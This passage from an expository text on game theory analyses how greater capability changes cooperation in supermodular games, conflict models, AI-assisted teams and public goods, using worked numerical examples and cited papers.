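The left-hand inequality holds because a_i″ is a best reply to a_j″, so returning to the old level can't give a higher payoff. The middle one holds because spillovers are positive and, by the theorem on equilibria, a_j″ is at least as high as a_j′. The last is the assumption that capability doesn't lower the player's own payoff. In the joint project, the four payoffs for player 1 are 0.2592, 0.208, 0.16 and 0.08. The proof also works for the smallest equilibrium and for the partner, whose payoff changes only through the actions.

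Player 1 gains 0.1792 in all. Greater capability would add 0.08 even if neither player changed its behaviour, and player 1's own move to 0.6 adds another 0.02. The remaining 0.0792, nearly half the gain, comes from feedback and depends on the partner's response.

Neither assumption follows from supermodularity. If each unit of θ_1 reduced player 1's payoff by an extra 0.5, perhaps through upkeep, the players would behave as before, but player 1's payoff would fall by 0.0708 because the upkeep would outweigh the gain from greater capability.

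Negative spillovers can also make capability harmful to its owner. Consider two rivals who each choose whether to arm. Each gets 4 if neither arms, 3 if it alone arms, 2 if both do and 0 if only the other does. This game is supermodular with arming as the higher action, and in its smallest equilibrium neither player arms. Now let greater capability add 1.5 to player 1's payoff whenever it arms. Arming becomes player 1's best action whatever player 2 does, and player 2 arms in response. Player 1 ends up with 3.5 instead of 4, even though greater capability did not reduce its payoff for any pair of actions.

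#### Ranking the equilibria of one game

A shorter chain of inequalities ranks the equilibria at a given capability. If a and b are both equilibria and a is higher, then under positive spillovers

u_i(a_i, a_j) ≥ u_i(b_i, a_j) ≥ u_i(b_i, b_j),

so every player does at least as well at a. Economists call this a *Pareto ranking*. Milgrom and Roberts require positive spillovers only when a player takes its own lowest action. Increasing differences does the rest, because a rise in the partner's cooperation is worth at least as much to a player who cooperates more. The largest equilibrium is therefore the best for everyone and the smallest the worst. Two equilibria in between may remain unranked, if one player cooperates more in the first and the other cooperates more in the second.

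Even the best equilibrium usually involves too little cooperation. With θ_1 = θ_2 = 1, each player in the joint project would get 0.2 at full cooperation, compared with 0.08 in equilibrium. Full cooperation is not an equilibrium because a player whose partner cooperates fully can get 0.245 by cutting back to 0.7. After player 1's improvement, full cooperation would give the players 0.55 and 0.2, which is again more than each gets in equilibrium. Milgrom and Roberts note that this is typical of smooth supermodular games with positive spillovers when the largest equilibrium lies below the maximum actions.

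### A supermodular game in which nobody cooperates

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The payoffs are usually written T for defecting against a cooperator, R for joint cooperation, P for joint defection and S for cooperating with a defector. Let T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = −1.

| | Partner defects | Partner cooperates |
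|---|---|---|
| Payoff from defecting | 1 | 4 |
| Payoff from cooperating | −1 | 3 |
| Gain from cooperating | −2 | −1 |

The gain from cooperating rises from −2 to −1 when the partner cooperates, so the game is supermodular. In general, a prisoner's dilemma is supermodular with cooperation as the higher action if R + P ≥ T + S, and here 4 ≥ 3. Strategic complementarity reduces the loss from cooperating when the partner cooperates, but both gains are still negative. Joint defection is therefore the only equilibrium, which makes it both the largest and the smallest.

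Greater capability satisfies the conditions of the equilibrium theorem if, for example, it adds some amount to a player's payoff whenever the player cooperates. If the addition is 0.5, player 1's gains from cooperating become −1.5 and −0.5, so player 1 still defects. If it is 1.5, player 1 would cooperate with a cooperator, but still defects because player 2 does. If it is 2.5, player 1 cooperates whatever player 2 does. Player 2 still defects and gets 4, while player 1 gets 1.5. In this equilibrium, player 1's greater capability increases player 2's payoff by 3 and its own by only 0.5.

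These conclusions apply to a game played once; repeated play can give players a reason to cooperate even though defection is better in each round.

### Two equilibria that survive any rise in capability

In a stag hunt, each player chooses between cooperating and a safe action. Player i receives θ_i if both cooperate, 0 if only i cooperates, and 1 from the safe action whatever the partner does, where θ_i increases with i's capability. The gain from cooperating is −1 if the partner plays safe and θ_i − 1 if the partner cooperates. The game is supermodular because the gain is larger when the partner cooperates. When the partner does cooperate, the gain also rises with capability.

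Whenever both capabilities exceed 1, there are two pure-strategy equilibria, one in which both players cooperate and one in which both play safe. Raising θ_1 from 1.1 to 1,000 removes neither, because a player that cooperates alone gets 0 at any capability. The equilibrium theorem still holds, but the largest equilibrium is already at full cooperation and the smallest stays at none. Raising θ_1 increases player 1's payoff in the largest equilibrium and leaves it at 1 in the smallest. If θ_2 is below 1, joint cooperation isn't an equilibrium, however capable player 1 is.

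A more capable player needs less confidence that its partner will cooperate. If player i thinks its partner will cooperate with probability p, its expected payoff from cooperating is pθ_i, which is at least 1 if p ≥ 1/θ_i. A player with θ_i = 2 needs 50 per cent confidence, and one with θ_i = 10 needs 10 per cent.

*Risk dominance* is a standard way to compare two such equilibria when players are unsure which one the others expect. For each equilibrium, one multiplies together what the two players would lose by deviating alone. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. Leaving joint cooperation costs player i θ_i − 1, and leaving joint safety costs each player 1, so joint cooperation is risk-dominant only if

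(θ_1 − 1)(θ_2 − 1) > 1.

Multiplying out and dividing by θ_1θ_2 gives 1/θ_1 + 1/θ_2 < 1, which means the confidence levels the two players need must add up to less than 100 per cent.

| θ_1 | θ_2 | Confidence needed by players 1 and 2 | Is joint cooperation risk-dominant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 67% and 67% | No |
| 4 | 1.5 | 25% and 67% | Yes |
| 10 | 1.1 | 10% and 91% | No |
| 12 | 1.1 | 8% and 91% | Yes |

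High capability in one player can therefore make up for low capability in the other, but it must be very high if the other gains little from joint work. With θ_2 = 1.1, θ_1 must exceed 11. Meeting the criterion does not show that the players will cooperate, since joint safety is an equilibrium whether or not the criterion is met.

An extra action can sometimes determine which equilibrium the players reach. Sobel (2019), in *Iterated weak dominance and interval-dominance supermodular games*, gives an example in which player 1 chooses between high, middle and low, and player 2 between high and low. If both choose high they get 3 each, and if both choose low they get 1 each. Both outcomes are equilibria. Middle gives player 1 a payoff of 1 whatever player 2 does, while low gives it 1 against low and 0 against high. Middle is therefore never worse for player 1 than low, and is better when player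 2 chooses high. If player 2 concludes that player 1 won't choose low, it does better by choosing high, which gives it 2 instead of 1 against middle and 3 instead of 0 against high. Player 1 then chooses high as well.

This reasoning doesn't help in the stag hunt above. Each action is strictly better than the other against some choice by the partner, so neither can be eliminated. It works in Sobel's example because player 1 has an action that gives player 2 a reason to choose high without exposing player 1 to the risk of choosing high alone.

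### How players reach an equilibrium, and which ones they leave

The comparisons of equilibria so far leave out how players get from one to another. Milgrom and Roberts study a broad class of learning processes in which, for any date, each player eventually chooses only actions that are justified by the others' play since that date, or that lie between the highest and lowest justified actions. An action is justified if no alternative would have done better against every combination of actions within the range the others have played since that date. The class includes replying to the partner's last action, *fictitious play* (replying to the average of all the partner's past actions) and Bayesian learning. In a supermodular game, every such process ends up between the smallest and largest equilibria, whereas in other games fictitious play can cycle forever.

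Milgrom and Roberts extend the result to players who don't know the others' payoffs, or even how many others there are, and who try actions and keep the one that does best on average. Their play may leave the range at the isolated dates when they experiment. In the joint project, such learning leads to (0.72, 0.56) after player 1's improvement, even if player 2 doesn't know that player 1's capability has changed.

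In the stag hunt, the range between the two equilibria contains every possible action, so the result doesn't rule any out. This problem can arise even when players share the same goal, as in Milgrom and Roberts' example of a team of managers who all want to maximise the same firm's profit. Adaptive behaviour leads the managers to the firm's optimum without explicit coordination if the game among them has only one equilibrium, but they can get stuck at a worse equilibrium if it has several.

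The prediction is sharper if the players start from an equilibrium and one of them becomes more capable. Every best reply to the old actions is then at least as high as before. If the players move to those replies, their next replies are at least as high as those, and so on until they reach a new equilibrium. Vives and Vravosinos report that this holds from any starting equilibrium, including those between the largest and smallest, and that it also holds for fictitious play and for players who adjust gradually in whichever direction raises their payoff. So if the conditions of the equilibrium theorem hold, greater capability can leave players where they were, but it can't set off learning that leads to less cooperation.

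Some equilibria nevertheless appear to involve less cooperation as capability rises. Besides its two equilibria without randomisation, the stag hunt has a third in which each player cooperates with the probability that makes the other indifferent between cooperating and not. That probability is 1/θ_i, where i is the other player. If both capabilities rise from 2 to 4, each player's chance of cooperating in this equilibrium falls from 50 to 25 per cent, and the chance that both cooperate falls from 25 to about 6 per cent. Someone who assumed that the players were always in this equilibrium would conclude that capability reduces cooperation.

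But learning doesn't lead players to the new randomised equilibrium. Players who each expect cooperation with probability 50 per cent are indifferent at θ_i = 2 and strictly prefer to cooperate at θ_i = 4. They move to joint cooperation, while the probability of cooperation in the randomised equilibrium falls. In *Comparative Statics by Adaptative Dynamics and the Correspondence Principle*, Echenique proves a general version of this result: if any action in a prediction falls as the parameter rises, the prediction must select an unstable equilibrium. Vives and Vravosinos state the result for predictions that vary continuously with the parameter. Echenique's later paper, *A weak correspondence principle for models with complementarities* (2004), adds that, under further regularity conditions, predictions that rise with the parameter select stable equilibria.

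In *Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements*, Echenique and Edlin (2004) show why randomised equilibria are unstable. They assume that players reply to their current beliefs without trying to influence later play, and that a player who sees actions at least as high as any it had thought possible comes to expect higher actions than before. Their result requires the gains from a higher action to rise strictly with the others' actions, as they do in the stag hunt.

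At θ_i = 2, if both players start out believing that the other will cooperate with a probability of 51 per cent instead of 50, both cooperate. Each sees the other cooperate, becomes more confident and cooperates again, so they move away from the randomised equilibrium. If they start at 49 per cent, the same process keeps them both playing safe. The randomised equilibrium is a tipping point, and a rise in capability lowers it, so a wider range of starting beliefs leads to cooperation.

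An equilibrium without randomisation can be unstable too. If the 0.2 is removed from the joint project, the best reply is 0.5θ_i a_j, up to the maximum of 1. With θ_1 = θ_2 = 1, the only equilibrium is that nobody contributes. With θ_1 = θ_2 = 3, zero contribution and full cooperation are both equilibria. But if both players contribute 0.01 by accident, each one's best reply is 0.015, then 0.0225, and so on up to full cooperation. At this capability, a small accidental contribution from each player is enough to start cooperation, whereas in the stag hunt each player needs confidence of at least 1/θ_i that the other will cooperate.

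When a game has several equilibria, none can attract play from every starting point, because players who start at another equilibrium may stay there. *On the Existence of Stable Equilibria in Monotone Games* shows that, under very general conditions, at least one equilibrium attracts play that starts nearby, but it also gives examples of games with strategic complements in which none does.

Benaïm and Faure's *Stochastic Approximation, Cooperative Dynamics and Supermodular Games* (2012) proves that play also converges under stochastic fictitious play, in which players respond to past behaviour while random shocks affect their payoffs. Hofbauer and Sandholm had conjectured in 2002 that this would hold for supermodular games in general. Convergence means that play eventually settles, but not necessarily at the most cooperative equilibrium.

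### How hard the equilibria are to compute

Players, or someone predicting their actions, may want to calculate an equilibrium instead of waiting for learning to reach one. *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (Etessami, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) studies how much computation this takes when each part of an action has N possible levels and the players' actions have d parts in total.

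Repeated best replies from the lowest actions lead to the smallest equilibrium, and from the highest actions to the largest. Each step before the process ends moves at least one part by at least one level, so with d parts of N levels each, it takes at most (N − 1)d steps. For two players with 1,001 levels each, the maximum is 2,000 steps.

Binary search is much faster when the goal is to find any one equilibrium. In the joint project with θ_1 = 1.5, a first guess of 0.5 for player 1's level gives a best reply of 0.45 from player 2, and player 1's best reply to that is 0.6375. This is higher than the guess, so there must be an equilibrium in the upper half of the range. A guess of 0.75 leads back to about 0.731, which is lower, so there must be an equilibrium between 0.5 and 0.75. Each guess halves the range, so the number of guesses grows only with the logarithm of N, and about ten are enough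 for 1,001 levels. Etessami and colleagues show that the method works for any two-player supermodular game in which one of the players has a single action.

The amount of computation grows quickly when cooperation has several parts. In the general version of this method, the logarithm of N is raised to a power equal to the total number of parts across all players, excluding those of the player with the most parts. If two players each choose effort, disclosure and restraint, the power is 3, and about 1,000 evaluations suffice for roughly 1,000 levels per part. With ten such players, the power is 27. Later methods are faster, but their worst-case computation still grows exponentially with the number of parts.

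Finding the largest or smallest equilibrium can be harder than finding any equilibrium. Etessami and colleagues prove that finding the largest or smallest is *NP-hard* when a short program describes the best replies and the number of levels is extremely large, even if there are only two players and each chooses the level of a single action. NP-hard means that a fast general method for this problem would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that have no known fast method.

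Their proof uses the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a logical formula. Each of 2ⁿ levels stands for one assignment, with one extra level at the top. A map leaves a level unchanged if its assignment satisfies the formula and otherwise moves it up by one. The top level is always a fixed point, so finding a fixed point is trivial. But the smallest fixed point is the first assignment that satisfies the formula, or the top level if none does, so finding it solves the original problem. A two-player supermodular game with the same equilibria is then easy to build, with one player copying the other's level and the other following the map.

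With a few thousand levels, a computer can check them all, so none of this is an obstacle. For larger problems, it matters which equilibrium a method finds, because the theorem about capability compares only the largest equilibria with each other and the smallest with each other. In the stag hunt, a fast method that returns any equilibrium could find the one where both players cooperate before a rise in capability and the one where both play safe after it, which would look like a fall in cooperation. Starting from the old equilibrium and following best replies avoids this error, because cooperation can't fall along that path, but it may take many more steps.

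## Capabilities that favour cooperation and capabilities that favour defection

The equilibrium theorem assumes that capability raises the gain from cooperating. The original joint project met this assumption because effort withheld from a partner earned nothing. But most capabilities have more than one use. A skilled programmer can improve a shared product or write a rival one, and the skill may add more to the rival product.

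Suppose a player puts a_i of one unit of effort into cooperation and the remaining 1 − a_i into its best alternative. Let C(a_i, a_j, θ_i) be what it earns from cooperating and D(1 − a_i, θ_i) what it earns from the alternative. Its payoff is

u_i = C(a_i, a_j, θ_i) + D(1 − a_i, θ_i) − any costs that don't depend on θ_i.

Moving a little effort into cooperation gains the marginal return to cooperation, C′, and gives up the marginal return to the alternative, D′. The costs cancel when one compares capabilities, so increasing differences holds exactly when

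∂C′/∂θ_i ≥ ∂D′/∂θ_i.

For a more capable player to prefer cooperation, capability must raise the marginal return to cooperation by at least as much as it raises the marginal return to the best alternative use of the same effort. A capability can therefore make cooperation far more productive and still reduce it, if it raises the return to the alternative even more. It can also increase cooperation without making it more productive. For example, a player who finishes its own work sooner may help because it has no better use for the remaining time.

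### A capability that helps with both activities

The following payoff adds an alternative to the joint project:

u_i = 0.5a_i + θ_i[a_i(0.2 + 0.5a_j) + 0.6(1 − a_i)] − a_i²/2.

A unit of effort in the project returns 0.2 + 0.5a_j, as before, and a unit of effort elsewhere returns 0.6. Capability multiplies both. The term 0.5a_i is a benefit of cooperating that doesn't depend on capability, such as goodwill. The cross-derivative is

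∂²u_i/∂a_i∂θ_i = 0.2 + 0.5a_j − 0.6 = 0.5a_j − 0.4,

which is positive only if a_j exceeds 0.8. Because θ_i multiplies both returns by the same factor, it adds more to whichever is already larger, and the project's return overtakes 0.6 only when the partner's level passes 0.8. (If θ_i multiplied the whole payoff, including the goodwill and the cost of effort, it would have no effect on behaviour.)

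Player i's best reply is 0.5 + θ_i(0.5a_j − 0.4), or the nearest end of the range if that falls outside 0 to 1:

| | Partner at 0.2 | Partner at 0.8 | Partner at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply with θ_i = 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Best reply with θ_i = 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

With θ_1 = θ_2 = 1, the only equilibrium is (0.2, 0.2). If θ_1 rises to 2, player 1's best reply to 0.2 drops to 0. Player 2's best reply to 0 is 0.1, and player 1's best reply to 0.1 is still 0, so the equilibrium moves to (0, 0.1).

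The actions remain strategic complements. The cross-derivative in the two players' actions is 0.5θ_i, so player 1 has even more reason than before to match its partner. But complementarity only reinforces the initial effect of capability. Here, greater capability leads player 1 to cooperate less, so player 2 cooperates less too. Player 1's payoff rises from 0.62 to 1.2, while player 2's falls from 0.62 to 0.605. Full cooperation would give them higher payoffs of 1.4 and 0.7, but if player 2 cooperated fully, player 1 would reduce its own cooperation to 0.7.

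If both players become more capable together, cooperation falls to zero by θ = 1.25. It stays there until θ = 5, when full cooperation becomes an equilibrium alongside no cooperation. At θ = 10, both players come to cooperate fully if each expects the other's cooperation level to be above 0.875, and not at all if each expects it to be lower. The largest equilibrium therefore falls with capability and then jumps to the maximum, even though the payoff formula stays the same.

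### Separating the skills

So far a single number θ_i has stood for skill at the project and skill at the alternative. Let p be player i's productive skill within the project and k its skill at the alternative, and suppose the alternative is taking: diverting some of the project's funds, say. Suppose also that the 0.5a_i comes from a penalty. Each unit of effort that the player diverts costs it 0.5 if someone finds out. If discovery is certain, the player loses 0.5(1 − a_i), which affects its choice in the same way as gaining 0.5a_i. Skill at concealment, c, is the chance of escaping discovery. The best reply becomes

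0.5(1 − c) + p(0.2 + 0.5a_j) − 0.6k,

again within the range 0 to 1. With p = k = θ_i and c = 0, this is the same as before.

| Skill | Effect on player i's best choice |
|---|---|
| Productive skill (p) | Rises by 0.2 + 0.5a_j per unit |
| Skill at taking (k) | Falls by 0.6 per unit |
| Skill at concealment (c) | Falls by 0.5 per unit |
| Better information | May rise or fall |

Productive skill favours cooperation here because it is useful only inside the project. If the player could use it equally well alone, it would also raise the return to the alternative, and the threshold would again be 0.8.

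Skill at taking can do more damage if the amount available to take depends on the partner's contribution. Suppose diverted effort returns 0.6k a_j per unit instead of 0.6k. Exploiting a partner then pays more the more that partner cooperates, and the cross-derivative in the two players' actions becomes 0.5p − 0.6k. This is negative when k exceeds five-sixths of p, so the actions become strategic substitutes and the game is no longer supermodular.

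Concealment reduces cooperation because it weakens a penalty for defecting. The same skill could favour cooperation in another setting. A player who is good at keeping secrets from outsiders, for example, risks less when its partner shares data with it, so both may disclose more. (Detecting a partner's past defections is a separate skill, which matters when players meet repeatedly.)

#### Why one capability score has no fixed sign

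A general capability score adds up several such skills, so two players can gain equally on the score while their cooperation moves in opposite directions. Suppose two players both start with p = k = 1 and c = 0, each has a partner at 0.4, and the score is p + k. Both choose a cooperation level of 0.3. Both scores then rise from 2 to 2.8. The player that improves to p = 1.6 and k = 1.2 raises its cooperation level to 0.42, while the player that improves to p = 1.2 and k = 1.6 lowers its level to 0.02.

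Different weights wouldn't solve this problem, since both players have improved at *every* skill. In general, the change in the best choice is

(0.2 + 0.5a_j)Δp − 0.6Δk − 0.5Δc,

where Δ means the change in each skill. Its sign depends on the proportions in which the skills grow and on how cooperative the partner is. A study that finds cooperation falling as a general score rises has learned something about the mix of skills in the players it sampled and the partners they faced. Another sample could show the opposite without any change in the players' goals.

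### Better information

Information is harder to classify, because it helps a player make whichever choice is better. Suppose cooperating is worth either 1 more or 2 less than defecting, with equal probability. A player who doesn't know which value applies defects, because cooperating is worth 0.5 less on average. A player who does know cooperates half the time. If cooperating is instead worth either 2 more or 1 less, the uninformed player always cooperates and the informed player still cooperates half the time. Information adds 0.5 to the player's expected payoff in both cases, but it raises average cooperation in the first case and lowers it in the second.

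Amir and Lazzati (2016), in *Endogenous information acquisition in Bayesian games with strategic complementarities*, study information in a more general setting. Each player buys a private signal about the *state*, an unknown number that affects everyone's payoff. The players then choose their actions without knowing how good the others' signals are. The game is supermodular, a higher state makes higher actions more worthwhile, and a higher signal leads a player to expect a higher state and higher signals for the others. One signal is better than another if its high values are more closely associated with high states, while the overall frequencies of signals and states stay the same.

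Under these assumptions, Amir and Lazzati prove that a better signal raises a player's expected payoff or leaves it unchanged, excluding the signal's cost. The proof can hold the other players' strategies fixed because they can't observe the improvement. If they could, they might respond to it, and Amir and Lazzati leave the general version of that problem open. Their result therefore doesn't imply that a player gains when its partners know it has become better informed.

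Amir and Lazzati also prove that better information spreads a player's actions out. Below some signal, the better-informed player chooses an action at least as low as it otherwise would, and above some possibly higher signal it chooses one at least as high. If the state is the value of working together, better information therefore means more cooperation after good news and less after bad news. The result doesn't determine whether cooperation rises or falls on average. Under a further condition, which they call restrictive, each player buys either the best signal available or the worst. The condition is roughly that quality makes signals more informative at an increasing rate.

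### When players can produce or fight over the product

In the examples with p and k, taking doesn't reduce the partner's payoff, and there's no contest over who gets what. Economists who study conflict model both. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, survey this work and present a model in which two players share no enforceable property rights. Player i has resources R_i and spends G_i of them on arms. The rest goes into production, where each unit yields β_i, so joint output is

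B = β_1(R_1 − G_1) + β_2(R_2 − G_2).

The players then contest the whole output. A *contest function* gives each player's chance of winning it, or equivalently its share if they divide it in proportion. In the ratio form, player 1's chance is

G_1^m / (G_1^m + G_2^m),

where m, which is at most 1 here, measures how decisive arms are. Each player's payoff is its chance of winning multiplied by B. "Arms" may stand for lawyers, lobbying or office politics as well as weapons, and production is the cooperative action.

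If the players are alike, each spends a fraction m/(m + 1) of its resources on arms. With m = 1 and one unit of resources each, both spend half a unit. If β_1 = β_2 = 1, their total output is then 1 instead of the 2 they could have produced unarmed, and each gets 0.5.

Now let player 1 become four times as productive. A player arms until one more unit of arms would gain as much, through a better chance of winning, as it would lose through lower output. With m = 1, this means

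G_2 B/(G_1 + G_2) = β_1 G_1 for player 1, and G_1 B/(G_1 + G_2) = β_2 G_2 for player 2.

Dividing one equation by the other gives (G_2/G_1)² = β_1/β_2. With β_1 = 4 and β_2 = 1, player 2 holds twice as many arms as player 1 and has a two-thirds chance of winning.

| | β_1 = 1 | β_1 = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1's production effort | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| Player 2's production effort | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Joint output | 1 | 2.5 |
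| Player 1's payoff | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Player 2's payoff | 0.5 | 1.67 |

Raising one player's productive skill thus makes that player more cooperative and the other much less so. With both players still at 0.5, raising β_1 to 4 raises output to 2.5. Another 0.01 of arms would then reduce output by 1.6 per cent if player 1 added it but by only 0.4 per cent if player 2 did, compared with 1 per cent for either player before. In the joint project, player 1's capability didn't appear in player 2's payoff, so only player 1's incentives needed checking. Here, player 1's capability also increases the prize for player 2, whose best use of effort is to fight for that prize.

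The theorems on supermodular games can't replace this calculation. With m = 1, equal productivities and one unit of resources each, the best reply to G_j is √(2G_j) − G_j. This rises until G_j reaches 0.5 and then falls, so arms are strategic complements below that level and strategic substitutes above it.

*The Distribution of Income in the Presence of Appropriative Activities* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1997) finds that various improvements in a player's productivity reduce its share of income in equilibrium, while larger initial resources increase its share. A player's payoff can still rise when its share falls. In the table, player 1's share falls from a half to a third, but output grows by more than enough to offset the smaller share.

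#### Skill at fighting

Garfinkel and Skaperdas also give a contest function in which one side has an advantage when both hold the same quantity of arms, as a defender often does. This advantage can represent skill at taking. Suppose each unit of player 1's arms counts for four of player 2's, and the players are otherwise alike, with m = 1, β_1 = β_2 = 1 and one unit of resources each. The same pair of conditions then gives arms of one-third for player 1 and two-thirds for player 2, so player 1 wins two-thirds of an output of 1.

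Player 1 spent half its resources on arms before it gained this skill. It now spends less, because more arms would add little to a share that is already large. If we measure cooperation by effort put into production, player 1 has become more cooperative, though it takes a third more of the output than before. In the formula with p and k, skill at taking lowered cooperation because each unit of diverted effort always returned the same amount. It can raise cooperation when returns to taking diminish quickly.

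#### The paradox of power

Capability can also mean having more resources. One might expect the richer side in a conflict to grow richer still, but Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argues that poorer or smaller contenders often improve their relative position. They have reason to fight harder, investing relatively more in conflict. Each side in his model divides its resources between productive effort E_i and fighting effort F_i. As Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, a reimplementation of the model, sets it out, the productive efforts combine into a joint income of

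A(E_1^(1/s) + E_2^(1/s))^s.

With s = 1, the two efforts simply add up, and larger values of s make them more complementary.

In the additive case with equal productivities, Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that both players buy the same quantity of arms, however unequal their resources, as long as neither runs out of resources. Suppose player 1 has 2 units, player 2 has 1, and m = 1. Each spends 0.75 on arms, which is 37.5 per cent of player 1's resources and 75 per cent of player 2's. Player 1 then contributes 1.25 of the output of 1.5, but each player gets half of the output.

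Hirshleifer calls the paradox strong when conflict eliminates the difference between the two sides, and weak when conflict only narrows it. He finds that the richer side gains relative to the poorer one only if conflict is decisive enough. The additive model helps explain why. Equality lasts only while the poorer side can match the richer side's arms, which requires its resources to exceed m/(m + 2) of the richer side's, where m is the decisiveness of conflict. The richer side can therefore have up to five times the poorer side's resources at m = 0.5, but only three times at m = 1. Complementary production also weakens the paradox, because the richer side then acquires more arms than the poorer one.

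#### When neither side arms

Both sides always arm under the ratio form, because if neither had arms, either could almost certainly win everything with the smallest weapon. *Cooperation, Conflict And Power In The Absence Of Property Rights* (Skaperdas, 1992) shows that a single interaction need not end in conflict, even though each agent can choose between production and coercion. It also shows that cooperation is compatible with one agent dominating the other.

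A first weapon must have a limited effect for this to happen. Suppose each player has one unit of resources and an even chance of winning when neither is armed, and let q be the rate at which a player's first arms raise its chance. Arming gains qB per unit and costs β_i/2, the player's half of the lost output. Neither player wants to begin arming if

2q ≤ β_i/B for both players.

Since each player has one unit of resources, β_i/B is player i's share of joint output when everyone produces. Full cooperation therefore requires weak arms and similar contributions to output, and the less productive player is the first to abandon it.

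To see what happens next, consider a contest that depends on the *difference* in arms, which Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe as the main alternative to the ratio form. Let player 1's chance of winning be 1/(1 + e^(−0.8(G_1 − G_2))), which makes q equal to 0.2. Each player must then contribute at least 40 per cent of the output. With β_1 = β_2 = 1, both contribute half, nobody arms and each gets 1. (These figures, and those that follow, are constructed for illustration.)

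As player 1's productivity rises to 1.5, player 2's contribution falls to 40 per cent of the total, and each gets 1.25. If player 1's productivity rises any further, player 2 arms. At β_1 = 3, player 2 spends about 0.65 of its single unit on arms and has a 63 per cent chance of winning. Player 1 still puts everything into production, so one could call this partial cooperation.

| Player 1's productivity | Player 2's arms | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
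|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 1.25 | 2.10 |

Player 1 gains nothing from doubling its productivity from 1.5 to 3, because player 2 arms just enough to capture the whole increase. This continues until β_1 reaches about 4, when player 2 has no more resources to put into arms. Skaperdas finds in his model that, other things being equal, an agent has less power the more its resources are worth, valued by their marginal productivity. This can happen, as in the example, because the less productive player gives up less by arming and so ends up with the better chance of winning.

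Here, greater fighting skill can make arming worthwhile for an unarmed player, whereas under the ratio form it lets an already armed player spend less on arms. Suppose both productivities are 1 again and the effectiveness of player 1's arms rises from 0.8 to 1.5. Player 1 had no arms before and now spends about 0.3 on them. Its payoff rises from 1 to 1.04, while player 2's falls from 1 to 0.67. Greater fighting skill is therefore most clearly harmful when it ends a peace that depended on arms being ineffective.

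### Teams that can use generative AI

A tool can also change a player's capability, and its effect depends on whether it adds to the player's effort or replaces it. Taitler and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Collaborating with GenAI*, model a manager who picks a team for a shared task. Each member chooses how much effort to put in and whether to use generative AI, which is free. These two choices determine the member's contribution. The contributions combine into a benefit that the members and the manager divide in fixed shares. AI fills in for anyone the manager leaves out.

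The benefit is a sum of terms, each the product of the contributions of some group of members, so more effort by one member never lowers the return to another's effort. Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that the choice of effort is a supermodular game once the team and the use of AI are fixed. They compare the largest equilibrium without AI to the largest equilibrium with it.

They also state that any two equilibria can be ranked, which is too strong. If four members' contributions combine as s_1s_2 + s_3s_4, for example, there can be one equilibrium in which only the first pair works and another in which only the second pair does, and neither is larger than the other. This error doesn't affect their comparison of the largest equilibria.

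In the main example, two members each receive 30 per cent of a benefit equal to 8s_1s_2, where s_1 and s_2 are their contributions. Member 1 contributes √e_1, where e_1 is its effort, and AI doesn't change this. Member 2 contributes √e_2 without AI and √(e_2 + 0.2) with it. Effort reduces their payoffs by ln(1 + e_1) and 3 ln(1 + e_2) respectively. Member 1 makes full effort in both cases. With AI, member 2's effort falls from 0.25 to 0, and the benefit falls from 4 to about 3.58.

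AI raises member 2's contribution at every level of effort, so judged by output it makes member 2 more capable. But it replaces member 2's effort because it lowers the return to further effort: the square root is steepest near zero, and AI already covers that part. If AI instead multiplied member 2's effort by 1.2 inside the square root, it would still make any given effort more productive, but member 2's effort would rise to about 0.35 and the benefit to about 5.18.

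Taitler and Ben-Porat prove that for any limit on how much AI adds to a contribution, however small, there are games in which AI moves a member from full effort to none. For example, suppose a worker earns 1 per unit of contribution and each unit of effort costs 0.995. Without AI, contribution equals effort, so full effort is just worthwhile. If AI then supplies 1 per cent of whatever the worker leaves undone, another unit of effort adds only 0.99, which is less than it costs. The worker therefore stops, and the contribution drops from 1 to 0.01.

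Such collapses require a worker who was already close to indifferent, and the theorem proves only that they are possible. Taitler and Ben-Porat add a proposition meant to show how large the loss can be, but as printed it gives an upper limit on the ratio of the benefit without AI to the benefit with it, which wouldn't establish any loss. In the simple case above, though, the ratio is 100, and it would be larger with a weaker tool and a cost of effort closer to 1.

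#### When the manager can replace people

Once member 2 in the main example makes no effort, the manager has no reason to keep paying it. Replacing member 2 with AI gives the same benefit of 3.58 and raises the manager's share from 1.43 to 2.50, because the manager keeps member 2's 30 per cent. If AI only multiplied effort, it would contribute nothing without member 2, and the manager could not make this replacement.

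Replacing someone with AI can also reduce the effort of those who remain. If team members' contributions are multiplied together, a lower contribution from one position lowers the return on everyone else's effort. Taitler and Ben-Porat show that the best team can include a person who contributes almost nothing beyond what AI would, because that person's presence sustains the others' effort. A manager who looks only at individual output would dismiss that person.

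In a simulation of 10,000 teams of up to twelve people, skills, costs and shares were drawn at random, and the benefit was the product of all contributions. The best team for the manager had ten to twelve members in about 70 per cent of cases and was very rarely of medium size. In most of the other cases, the best team had no people and AI did all the work.

In the simulations, the manager then dropped members as if the others' effort would stay the same. The remaining members adjusted their effort, the manager reconsidered, and the process repeated until nobody else was worth dropping. In roughly 80 per cent of cases this left nobody on the team, even though the manager had usually started with a large team that was the best one available. The simulations assume extreme complementarity, in which one contribution of zero makes the whole benefit zero. If contributions added up instead, each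 member's best effort would not depend on the others', so dropping one person would not affect how hard the rest worked.

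## When one player's cooperation replaces another's

If one neighbour clears the snow from a shared drive, the other has little reason to shovel. Their efforts are strategic substitutes, whereas the equilibrium theorem assumed complements. With substitutes, when one player becomes more capable and cooperates more, its partner cuts back, and the more capable player may end up doing all the work.

### A public good

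A cleared drive is a *public good*: everyone who shares it benefits, whoever did the work. Suppose player i contributes g_i to such a good, and let G be the total of all contributions. Player i's payoff is

u_i = 2√G − g_i/θ_i.

Everyone gets the same benefit, 2√G, which grows more slowly as G rises. The burden of contributing falls only on the contributor, and it is smaller for a more capable player supplying the same amount. The contribution g_i is the player's cooperation level, although here it can exceed 1.

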